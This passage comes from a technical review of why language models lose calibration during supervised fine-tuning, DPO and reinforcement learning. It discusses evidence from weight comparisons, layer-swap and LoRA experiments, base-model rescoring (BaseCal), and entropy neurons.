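About 48% of the fall in entropy occurs during supervised fine-tuning, 40% during DPO and 13% in the last stage. The split depends on the measure. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for only a quarter of the added errors but 42% of the rise in the share of confident answers that are wrong, which is the better measure of lost calibration. DPO's share is steadier, between 38% and 46% on all four measures, so preference tuning clearly matters in this series but accounts for less than half of the change.

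Some of the early fall in entropy may come from learning the answer format rather than from greater confidence in the facts. Suppose a base model asked for the capital of France gives "The" a probability of 0.40 as the first word, "Paris" 0.42 and "Lyon" 0.18. If supervised fine-tuning teaches it to start with the name, and nothing else changes, "Paris" rises to 0.70 and "Lyon" to 0.30. Entropy drops from 1.04 to 0.61 nats, although the ratio of the two cities' probabilities stays the same. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare probabilities among the candidate answers alone.

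The argument that cross-entropy loss favours calibration applies only to the kind of data the model trains on. The supervised stage used a mix of about 940,000 instruction examples, and a model can be well calibrated on those while being overconfident about obscure films and politicians. The doubling of the share of wrong answers in this stage therefore does not necessarily contradict the argument.

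All these figures describe the output. Nobody has published readouts from every layer at all four checkpoints, although the weights are public. Using the same lens for all of them would show how much of the sharpening from each training stage (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) occurs at each layer.

### Zephyr and the length of answers

The same paper also follows Zephyr, a chat model made from Mistral 7B by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The confident errors nearly vanish and then return in force:

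| Stage | Average tokens, correct / wrong answers | First-token entropy (nats) | First-token margin | High-confidence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.0 / 3.2 | 3.148 | 1.586 | 186 |
| Supervised | 9.6 / 12.5 | 1.981 | 1.466 | 13 |
| DPO | 29.3 / 40.9 | 0.698 | 3.847 | 655 |

Huang and colleagues treat the first token as the decision point, regardless of answer length. That works for Tülu 3, whose answers average about three tokens at every stage. Zephyr often answers in one or more sentences, which usually start with a word such as "The". An entropy of 0.698 there may reflect only a habitual opening, and the model's uncertainty about a name may appear ten tokens later.

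The error counts are also hard to compare because confidence is measured as a geometric mean, and the less predictable words in a full sentence lower it. The paper attributes the supervised model's 13 errors to this effect. At a threshold of 0.80, the supervised model makes 1,473 errors and the base model makes 1,341.

Length can also raise the mean. When all the uncertainty in an answer falls on one token, that token needs a probability of at least 0.86 for a three-token answer to reach a confidence of 0.95, but only 0.21 for a 30-token answer. Some of Zephyr's 655 high-confidence errors could therefore be answers with considerable uncertainty. The reported lengths also seem inconsistent, because the paper gives a limit of 32 tokens for this run but the average wrong answer is longer than that.

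### Capping the margin

If unlimited growth of the implicit margin causes overconfidence, a limit on it should help. Huang and colleagues tested this with a bounded version of DPO, which replaces $\beta\,\Delta r$ in the loss with the smaller of $\beta\,\Delta r$ and a ceiling:

$$M_{\max}=M_0\,\exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln|V|}\right)$$

$H_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's entropy and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, so the ceiling is lower where the reference model is less certain. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, the slope of its loss is zero. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the main setting of 3.8 for $M_0$, this happens at an implicit margin of 38 or less. Ordinary DPO has a slope of 0.0022 at 38, about 4% of its starting value, so the ceiling removes only a small slope whose effect has to accumulate over many updates.

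The training runs used 3,000 preference pairs and started from Mistral 7B Instruct, which was already tuned for chat. Before these runs, the model made 1,615 high-confidence errors.

| Epochs | Errors, DPO | Errors, bounded | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, bounded | ECE, DPO | ECE, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
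| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The bounded version makes 35% fewer high-confidence errors than ordinary DPO after eight epochs (passes through the data), but 2.4% fewer after one. Developers rarely run DPO for eight epochs, so they could expect a reduction closer to 2.4%.

The bound doesn't stop calibration from getting worse either. Under bounded DPO, ECE rises from 0.279 to 0.363, while accuracy stays the same and the number of high-confidence errors falls. Confidence must have risen mostly below the 0.95 threshold. But the ECE figures are uncertain because two tables in the paper disagree. For a one-epoch DPO run with the same 1,630 errors, one gives an ECE of 0.282 and the other gives 0.377.

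Results from three values of $\beta$ fit the RLHF formula better. One epoch of ordinary DPO raised the first-token logit margin on the test questions from 3.61 to 3.79 with a $\beta$ of 0.2, to 3.90 with 0.1 and to 4.07 with 0.05. At the optimum, halving $\beta$ would double the shift in log-odds. Each halving multiplied the measured rise by about 1.6, which is plausible for a model that stopped training well short of the optimum. High-confidence errors also increased as $\beta$ fell, from 1,595 at 0.2 to 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,701 at 0.05.

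The link between margins and errors does not hold when the data changes. With preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations collected by Anthropic, DPO raised the average test margin to 3.67, and the model made 1,718 high-confidence errors. With UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the other runs, the margin was higher, at 3.90, but there were fewer such errors, at 1,630. In Qwen3 8B, the margin stayed near 2.2, and the bounded version made about 3% more errors than ordinary DPO. The average test margin is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will be confidently wrong, and in practice the margin does not always keep growing.

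### Different losses on the same data

Successive checkpoints differ in their data as well as their loss. To isolate the loss, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B Instruct in three ways on the same 35,000 examples, for 1,600 steps each. The examples covered the tasks used for testing and included yes-or-no checks of the model's own answers. These are averages over seven tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
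|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning performs best by a wide margin. The experiment doesn't show that GRPO and DPO create overconfidence, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident. Both methods lowered its ECE, although Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that the methods made its confidence less reliable. Only DPO's lower AUROC supports that claim. In their discussion, Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy. That could account for most of GRPO's 0.028 improvement, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points, but it leaves a third of DPO's improvement unexplained.

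Reinforcement learning can also push confidence to extremes that don't match accuracy. Xie and colleagues sorted the GRPO model's TriviaQA answers by confidence and split them into ten equal groups. In the fifth group, 44% of the answers were right, but the model's average confidence was 0.011. In the next group, 67% were right, and the average confidence was 0.959. Accuracy rose gradually between the two groups while confidence jumped from almost 0 to almost 1, so the model was underconfident in the fifth group and overconfident in the sixth.

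Supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration in this experiment, whereas in Tülu 3 the wrong share doubled at that stage, probably because the training data differed. Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of question that they tested, with answers labeled right or wrong, so cross-entropy loss directly trained the probabilities that the test measured. A general instruction dataset has far fewer such examples.

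### Preference collapse and its repair

Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse carries over from pairs of responses to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is in its basic form ordinary supervised training on questions with known answers. They used 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, and tested on other questions from these datasets and on a new one, ARC-Challenge. The table gives the ECE of the chosen answer:

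| Model | Familiar datasets: aligned | temperature scaling | fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: aligned | temperature scaling | fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

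Fine-tuning is the best method for every model on the familiar datasets, and accuracy rises slightly. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling does better than fine-tuning for Vicuna and equally well for Tülu 3, so part of fine-tuning's advantage comes from training on similar questions.

If alignment merely scaled up the unembedding, dividing the logits by the right temperature would completely undo the damage to calibration. On the familiar datasets, temperature scaling removes 42% to 60% of the error. The remaining error might predate alignment, or the fitted temperatures might not be the best ones. If neither explains it, alignment must have changed the margins by different amounts on different questions.

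Preference collapse doesn't easily explain Vicuna's ECE of 0.142. Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as a model trained with RLHF, but its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared. Because this training used no preference pairs, the calibration error must come from the supervised stage or the base model. The paper also doesn't compare the degree of collapse on preference pairs with overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, which would test the proposed link directly.

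Too much supervised training can harm calibration. In a second variant, Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty on calibration error. On the familiar datasets, Tülu 3's accuracy rose to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Without the penalty, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor.

### Overconfidence after a reasoning trace

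Most of this evidence concerns short answers. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the answer token depends on text it has just produced. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 42, and a model reaches 42 in 60 of 100 attempts and other numbers in the rest. In each attempt, the result appears in the reasoning before the final answer, so the model gives the answer token a probability of 0.99. Its average confidence is therefore 0.99, but its accuracy is 0.60.

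Once the model has written "so the total is 42", a probability of 0.99 for 42 as the final answer is a good next-token prediction, so no layer has made an error at that token. The uncertainty was present earlier, at the steps where different attempts took different paths, and the trace never justified the certainty at the answer token. A layer-by-layer readout there would mostly show where the model copies its conclusion. To find where the overconfidence arises, researchers would have to choose the right position in the text before choosing a layer.

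Asking the model to check its finished solution doesn't necessarily restore its uncertainty. Xie and colleagues used their yes-or-no check on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before further training, nine of ten equal groups of answers had an average confidence of 1.000, although accuracy in those groups ranged from 84% to 99%. Confidence was just as saturated on several multiple-choice tasks that involved no written reasoning, so written reasoning can't be the only cause. After supervised fine-tuning, average confidence in the ten groups ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 and was lowest where accuracy was lowest, so a calibrated reading is possible after the solution is finished.

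*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* uses this separation between positions in training. It first shows that, if an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its right responses, a training step that improves accuracy works against one that improves calibration. Its method therefore has the model state its confidence in words after its reasoning. The correctness reward trains only the reasoning tokens, and a separate calibration reward trains only the confidence tokens. Across five maths benchmarks, the method reduced ECE from 0.435 for the original Qwen3 8B to 0.128, with accuracy about equal to that of ordinary GRPO. The same layers process both groups of tokens, so the gain doesn't depend on using different layers for reasoning and confidence.

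## Whether the change lies in the unembedding or in earlier weights

If an aligned model is overconfident because fine-tuning changed its unembedding, restoring the base model's unembedding matrix should fix its calibration. If the cause is changes to the last few layers, restoring those layers should fix it. If the cause is changes at every depth, neither replacement will be enough. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when researchers restore only one part of an aligned model to its base weights.

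| Part restored | If the unembedding changed | If the late layers changed | If all depths changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Calibration returns | No effect | Little effect |
| Last few layers | No effect | Calibration returns | Partial improvement |
| All earlier layers | No effect | No effect | Partial improvement |

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that swaps layers between base and tuned models and measures calibration. Zhou swapped the layers but measured distances between distributions and choices between tokens. The evidence on calibration is less direct and comes from a method that uses the base model's output layer, from comparisons of weights, and from training runs that update only some layers.

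### Reading a swap experiment

Swapping layers could mislead researchers about which ones cause overconfidence if the late layers' effect on confidence depends on the early ones, as Zhou found for token choices. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.25 to expected calibration error (ECE), and restoring the late layers removes 0.20 of it. Restoring the early layers instead might remove 0.17, so the first result alone would not prove that the late layers are responsible. Researchers should therefore also put the fine-tuned model's late layers into the base model and see whether it becomes overconfident.

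A swap can also lower ECE just by disrupting the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) deletes layers from a small encoder that makes decisions in a single pass. The ranking of items stays nearly intact, but the probabilities change scale. With six layers gone, ECE on synthetic test sets is 0.392, and a single fitted temperature cuts it to 0.028, lower than the intact model's 0.059. The fitted temperature is 0.24, which multiplies the logits by about four, so the deletion made the output much too flat. In an overconfident model, a restored layer that fits badly with its neighbours could lower ECE by flattening the output, even if that layer had nothing to do with the overconfidence. Testing random weight changes of the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from disruption alone.

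### Scoring an aligned model's answers with its base model

Tan and colleagues' method, BaseCal, comes closest to testing the unembedding. It relies on base models being better calibrated than fine-tuned ones. Neither of its two versions needs labelled answers.

In the re-scoring version, the aligned model writes an answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a question $x$. The base model then reads the same question and answer, and the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens becomes the confidence:

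$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This requires running a second model. The cheaper version takes the aligned model's final hidden state $h$, applies a learned linear map, and passes the result to the base model's output layer:

$$\tilde p=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U^{\text{base}}(Wh+b)\bigr)$$

To train the map, Tan and colleagues fed identical questions and answers to both models. They kept both models frozen and fitted $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared distance between the mapped state and the base model's final state at each token. They trained on 10,000 questions per dataset, or all 3,022 available for WebQuestions, and used up to 2,000 more to decide when to stop training.

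They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B on four free-form question sets and MMLU. These are ECEs averaged over the three models, calculated from the published results:

| Dataset | Aligned model's own probabilities | Base model re-scores | Map and base output layer | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
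| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |

Tan and colleagues report average ECE reductions of 42.9% for re-scoring and 35.3% for the map against the best unsupervised baselines. Both figures match a comparison with a single baseline, confidence stated in words, which had an average ECE of 0.287. The reductions are about 30% and 20% against the best baseline for each model and dataset, and 55.7% and 49.8% against the aligned models' own probabilities.

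On Natural Questions and SQuAD, even the base model's scores are poorly calibrated, perhaps partly because they average token probabilities. If the first token of a three-token name has a probability of 0.1 and the other two have probabilities near 1, the average is about 0.7. Temperature scaling does much better on these datasets, but it needs labels and transfers poorly. When Tan and colleagues fitted each method for Llama on one free-form dataset and tested it on another, temperature scaling's ECE was on average 0.089 higher than on its own dataset. The map's ECE hardly changed, so post-training seems to have affected the final states in a fairly similar way across question sets.

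The map also lowers ECE on TriviaQA after each stage of OLMo 2's post-training: from 0.163 to 0.058 after supervised fine-tuning, from 0.196 to 0.027 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and from 0.212 to 0.031 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

BaseCal can only help where the base model is better calibrated than the tuned one, which is not always the case. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on classifying 500 requests by intent. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in five pairs but better in three. One of those three was Qwen2.5 7B, whose calibration BaseCal improves on trivia. Here, tuning alone roughly halved its ECE. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested base-model scores on five Qwen3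 models and five datasets, including maths problems. The scores did worse than self-consistency, which measures how often sampled answers agree.

### What the map reveals about the unembedding

The most direct test of the unembedding hypothesis would be to apply the base output layer to the aligned model's hidden states without the map. Tan and colleagues don't report this test, although it needs only one extra matrix multiplication per token. For Llama on TriviaQA, the aligned model's ECE is 0.173, and the map reduces it to 0.039. If the base output layer alone reduced it to about 0.039, a changed unembedding would explain most of the overconfidence. If ECE stayed near 0.173, the cause would have to be in the hidden states.

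Their plot of 2,500 TriviaQA examples shows that the final hidden states have changed. The aligned model's states are clearly separate from the base model's, and the mapped states closely overlap them. If only the unembedding had changed, the aligned and base models' states would be identical. But the difference could mostly reflect tone or formatting and have little effect on confidence in an answer.

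It's tempting to treat the map's success as further evidence against the unembedding. But the map and the base output layer can be written as one step:

$$W_U^{\text{base}}(Wh+b)=\bigl(W_U^{\text{base}}W\bigr)h+W_U^{\text{base}}b$$

The right-hand side multiplies the aligned model's unchanged final state by a different output matrix and adds a constant. So the final state still holds enough information for a linear readout to recover much of the base model's calibration, as Tan and colleagues also conclude. The result doesn't show where the overconfidence arose, because a new output matrix could correct a distortion from layer 5 just as well as one from the old unembedding.

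They also trained maps to match only the direction of the base model's states, not their length. On MMLU, these maps had ECEs of 0.022 to 0.040, lower than the standard maps. On TriviaQA, their ECEs were between 0.50 and 0.61, and their Brier scores were almost identical to their ECEs. Both measures roughly equal accuracy when every confidence is close to zero, so the maps had probably flattened the output almost completely. The length of the state sets the scale of the logits here, so a map can get the direction right and still give useless probabilities.

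One of the baselines, DACA, divides the aligned model's logits by a single temperature, chosen to match the base model's probabilities on questions where both models pick the same answer. On MMLU, this removes 56% to 77% of the ECE. For Qwen, it leaves an ECE of 0.070, whereas a temperature fitted on labelled answers leaves 0.226. Both methods adjust only one number, so the worse result reflects how Tan and colleagues fitted the labelled temperature and doesn't show that Qwen's distortion is too complex for one number to correct. Dividing by a temperature corrects a uniform stretch of the logits. A larger unembedding would produce such a stretch, but so could changes in the hidden states.

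### Where fine-tuning changes the weights

Another way to look for the source is to compare the weights before and after training, but the changes can be very small. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, less toxic. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the average change in norm was below 0.00001 everywhere except in the unembedding, where it was below 0.001.

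Lee and colleagues trace the drop in toxicity to layers before the unembedding. Tiny changes in many feed-forward weights together shifted the residual stream so that it no longer strongly activated the neurons that promote toxic words. Those neurons had hardly changed, and when Lee and colleagues made seven of them ten times as sensitive, toxicity returned to 0.458. So changing one part of a model can undo the effect of training even if training hardly changed that part. Restoring a part's base weights avoids this problem because it has little effect if training hardly changed them.

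Newer models also show changes at all depths. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning. In ten models, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers and the matrices inside them, though the normalisation weights hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) gives similar figures for an overlapping set of models.

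Some of the weights that appear unchanged may have received updates too small to store. The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so updates much smaller than that are lost to rounding.

The spread over layers counts against the idea that preference tuning edits mainly the late layers. It's weaker evidence about the unembedding, because the breakdown covers the transformer layers. Lee and colleagues had suggested that the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps changes small and distributed. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how such a penalty affects the number of weights that change, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on a Qwen2.5 7B model. The share of unchanged weights was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The similarity between the training text and the model's own text mattered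 more. DPO changed more than 90% of the weights in Zephyr, where they judged the two to be dissimilar.

### Why small weight changes can have large effects

For small updates, the change in a logit margin $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta m\approx\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial m}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\Delta W_{ij}$$

This sum depends on the size of the update, but also on how sensitive the margin is to each weight and whether the individual effects reinforce each other or cancel out.

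In the opening example, raising a wrong answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.95 took an extra 3.35 on its logit. A normalised state with 4,096 entries of typical size 1 has a length of 64. If the answer's row in the unembedding changes by a vector of length 0.052 in the direction of that state, its logit rises by 64 × 0.052, or about 3.35. This takes an average change of about 0.0008 in 4,096 weights, out of 525 million in the unembedding of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the same vector to all 128,256 rows changes the matrix 358 times as much by the usual norm, but the probabilities stay the same because every logit rises equally.

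In earlier layers, the amount of weight change is an even weaker guide to the effect on the output, because later layers can amplify or cancel the change. In Tülu 3 8B, for example, DPO changed only 19% of the weights, far fewer than supervised fine-tuning usually does. But Huang and colleagues found that it lowered first-token entropy almost as much as supervised fine-tuning did.

### Training only some of the layers

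Researchers can also freeze part of a model and see whether alignment still works. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) applies preference tuning to just the top or bottom layers of two Llama base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, these are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chat responses that corrects for length:

| Layers trained | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Top layer | 4.0% |
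| Top three | 4.1% |
| Bottom layer | 14.9% |
| Bottom three | 16.4% |

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for the same model, learning rate and $\beta$, so it adds little independent support.

Other studies point to different layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Zhao, Gong and colleagues, found that in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the layers between 20% and 80% of the depth stayed stable during supervised fine-tuning, while the final layers were highly sensitive. Even so, the method it recommends updates the middle layers, and this beat standard low-rank tuning by up to 10.2%. The blog post *Alignment may be localized* places preference alignment in a few mid-layer circuits of one model. *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (Shi, 2024) found that freezing the less important layers improved performance,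 and that tuning only the most critical ones reduced it only slightly.

These results may not conflict, because the best layers to train may not be the ones that ordinary fine-tuning changes most. The bottom layer has an advantage when trained alone, since every later layer can process what it adds. None of these results concerns calibration, but the models with only their bottom layers trained would be a useful test, since their late layers and unembedding still have the base weights. If such a model were overconfident after preference tuning, changes to the late weights couldn't be necessary for overconfidence, even if a logit lens showed the margin rising in the last few layers.

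### Low-rank tuning as a test

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune models cheaply, can provide a similar test. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072 entries, 0.8% as many as $W$. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) applies such updates to the attention and feed-forward projections inside each layer, but not to the unembedding.

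If the unembedding and the final normalisation stay frozen, the tuned model turns its last hidden state into probabilities exactly as the base model does, so any overconfidence that appears during training must come from the hidden states. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that instruction tuning makes models visibly overconfident on MMLU whatever dataset the developers used. A supervised run on public data, without preference pairs, should therefore be enough to produce overconfidence.

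Researchers would have to check the settings of each run, because some runs also train parts outside the layers. *LIRA* (2026), a method for distributing the rank among matrices, updates any task-specific output heads along with the low-rank matrices. Researchers would also have to give the two models the same prompt, to exclude the chat-template effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured.

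A calibrated result would be harder to interpret than an overconfident one. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which overconfidence grew with the number of trainable parameters, so a low-rank model might stay calibrated only because it changed less. A second run that also adapts the unembedding, with the same total number of trainable parameters, would help to show whether this or the frozen unembedding explains the result. Even if the frozen-unembedding run becomes overconfident, part of the overconfidence from full fine-tuning could still come from the unembedding. Mukherjee and colleagues found that full reinforcement learning makes updates of nearly full rank, at least 99.2% of the maximum in the four models they list, whereas LoRA restricts updates to low rank.

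LoRA would also make the restoration experiment easier, because setting $BA$ to zero in a layer restores its base weights exactly. Researchers could switch off the updates in the last eight layers, then in the first eight, and measure accuracy, ECE and AUROC each time without loading a second model.

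## Interventions on the components that set confidence

Comparing weights shows where fine-tuning changed a model, but not which parts set its confidence. To find those parts, researchers alter the activity of one component while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. The best understood are a small group of neurons in the last layer. They are a plausible source of overconfidence because reducing their activity would raise a model's confidence without changing its answers.

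### Entropy neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes a single number, its activation. It multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last layer raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a group called entropy neurons, whose output weights are unusually large but hardly affect the logits directly. Training normally penalises large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if they did nothing useful.

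Entropy neurons write mostly in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the unembedding responds to it. These values drop almost to zero for the dozen or so weakest directions. Writing in those directions still increases the norm of the residual stream. The final normalisation divides the whole stream by its norm, so every logit margin shrinks.

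Suppose two tokens have a logit margin of 4, which gives the leading one a probability of 0.982. A neuron then adds an ignored component that is perpendicular to the original vector and just as long. The total length grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the margin and the probability become

$$m'=\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}=2.83,\qquad p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.83}}=0.944$$

The order of the tokens stays the same. The effect also works in reverse, so if fine-tuning silenced this neuron, confidence would rise from 0.944 to 0.982, whether or not the answer was right.

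To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues used mean ablation, which fixes a neuron's activation at its average over a sample of text. They measured the resulting change in loss in two ways for each neuron. Letting the normalisation recompute its divisor gave the neuron's total effect, while holding the divisor at its original value left out any effect that passes through the normalisation.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but the total effect was much larger for six entropy neurons. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In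 a version of the model without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither entropy nor loss.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes more active when the text repeats an earlier passage, where the model is very confident about the next token. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level, entropy fell by up to 70% on artificially repeated text and by up to 20% on natural repetitions. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right but reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

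Attention heads in layers 5 and 6 detect the repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of these heads, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level on unrepeated text. A change in layer 5 can therefore alter confidence through a last-layer neuron whose weights stay the same.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. An uncertain model's output tends to resemble the overall token frequencies, so these neurons can change confidence by moving the output toward or away from those frequencies. In the ablation test, holding the logits fixed along the frequency direction removed much of the neurons' effect.

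One token-frequency neuron lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, though one would expect the opposite. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. Unlike entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons can change which answer ranks first, because they shift the scores of common and rare names by different amounts.

These experiments measured entropy and loss on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show how much either kind of neuron contributes to calibration when a model answers questions.

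### Entropy neurons before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for changes to entropy neurons in three model families. They kept the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights $w$ and calculated, for each one,

$$\text{LogitVar}(w)=\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{W_U w}{\lVert W_U\rVert_{\text{row}}\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

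The variance is taken over the vocabulary, and the denominator corrects for the length of the weight vectors. A low value means the neuron shifts all logits by about the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. Du and colleagues counted the ten neurons with the lowest values as entropy neurons. For neurons on both models' lists, they also compared the ratio of weight size to the logarithm of this variance. The last column gives the average difference as a percentage of the typical ratio, which is 0.088.

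| Base model and its post-trained version | Shared entropy neurons, out of 10 | Difference in ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | 8 | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised only | 10 | 0.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 9 | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B, supervised only | 8 | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Instruct | 9 | 1.9% |

Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that post-training leaves these neurons' output weights nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning usually changes individual weights very little, so the weights were likely to be similar in both models whatever the neurons do.

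The comparison also leaves out how active the neurons are. If the neuron's activation in the example above were half as high in the aligned model, the ignored component would be only half as long as the rest of the vector. The margin would then be 3.58 instead of 2.83, and confidence would be 0.973 instead of 0.944, but the two lists of entropy neurons would still match perfectly. The repetition experiment shows that earlier layers can produce this kind of change.

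The lists may not contain the right neurons either. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) selected entropy neurons without requiring large weights, and found that those in Llama 3 8B had smaller weights than other neurons. If Llama 3.1 8B is similar, keeping only the top quarter of neurons by weight size would discard many of its entropy neurons.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can weaken the mechanism. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, ablating the three neurons had a smaller effect in a fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium that kept its LayerNorm. However, that model was a control for removing LayerNorm, not an aligned chat model. To test aligned models directly, researchers could record the neurons' activations in an aligned model and its base model on the same questions. They could then set each neuron in the aligned model to its value in the base model and measure how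 much expected calibration error (ECE) falls.

### Two interventions in Phi-2

To find the cause of the late confidence-correction phase they had found in Phi-2, Joshi and colleagues first removed the unembedding directions with the smallest 5%, 10% and 15% of singular values, which include the directions that entropy neurons use. Accuracy hardly changed. ECE fluctuated slightly, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin fluctuated more. In the middle layers, calibration sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

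Joshi and colleagues conclude from this that the small singular values contribute little to calibration, but the test barely affects entropy neurons. These neurons lengthen the stream, and the normalisation divides by its full length, including any part the unembedding ignores. Removing directions that the unembedding already ignores should therefore change little, even if entropy neurons do all the late correction. To disable entropy neurons, researchers would have to delete the ignored component from the stream *before* the normalisation.

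The second intervention adds a vector to the residual stream. Joshi and colleagues noticed that the stream changes substantially from layer 28 on, when ECE starts to fall. They took the update made by each of the last three layers, scaled it to length 1 and averaged the three:

$$\hat c=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{A_i-A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i-A_{i-1}\rVert},\qquad A_i'=A_i+\eta\,\hat c$$

Here $A_i$ is the stream after layer $i$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the intervention. Adding this calibration direction lowered Phi-2's ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction calculated from MMLU's humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. The calibration direction didn't lie mainly in the directions that the unembedding ignores, so it probably works differently from entropy neurons.

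The result has simpler explanations than a dedicated calibration mechanism. Adding the average late update to an earlier layer partly applies the last layers' changes early, so the readout there may improve just because it becomes more like Phi-2's well-calibrated output. Almost any added vector would also lengthen the residual stream vector and flatten the probabilities, and Joshi and colleagues don't describe a control with a random vector of the same length. But flattening alone can't easily explain the improvement on TruthfulQA, where Phi-2 was underconfident.

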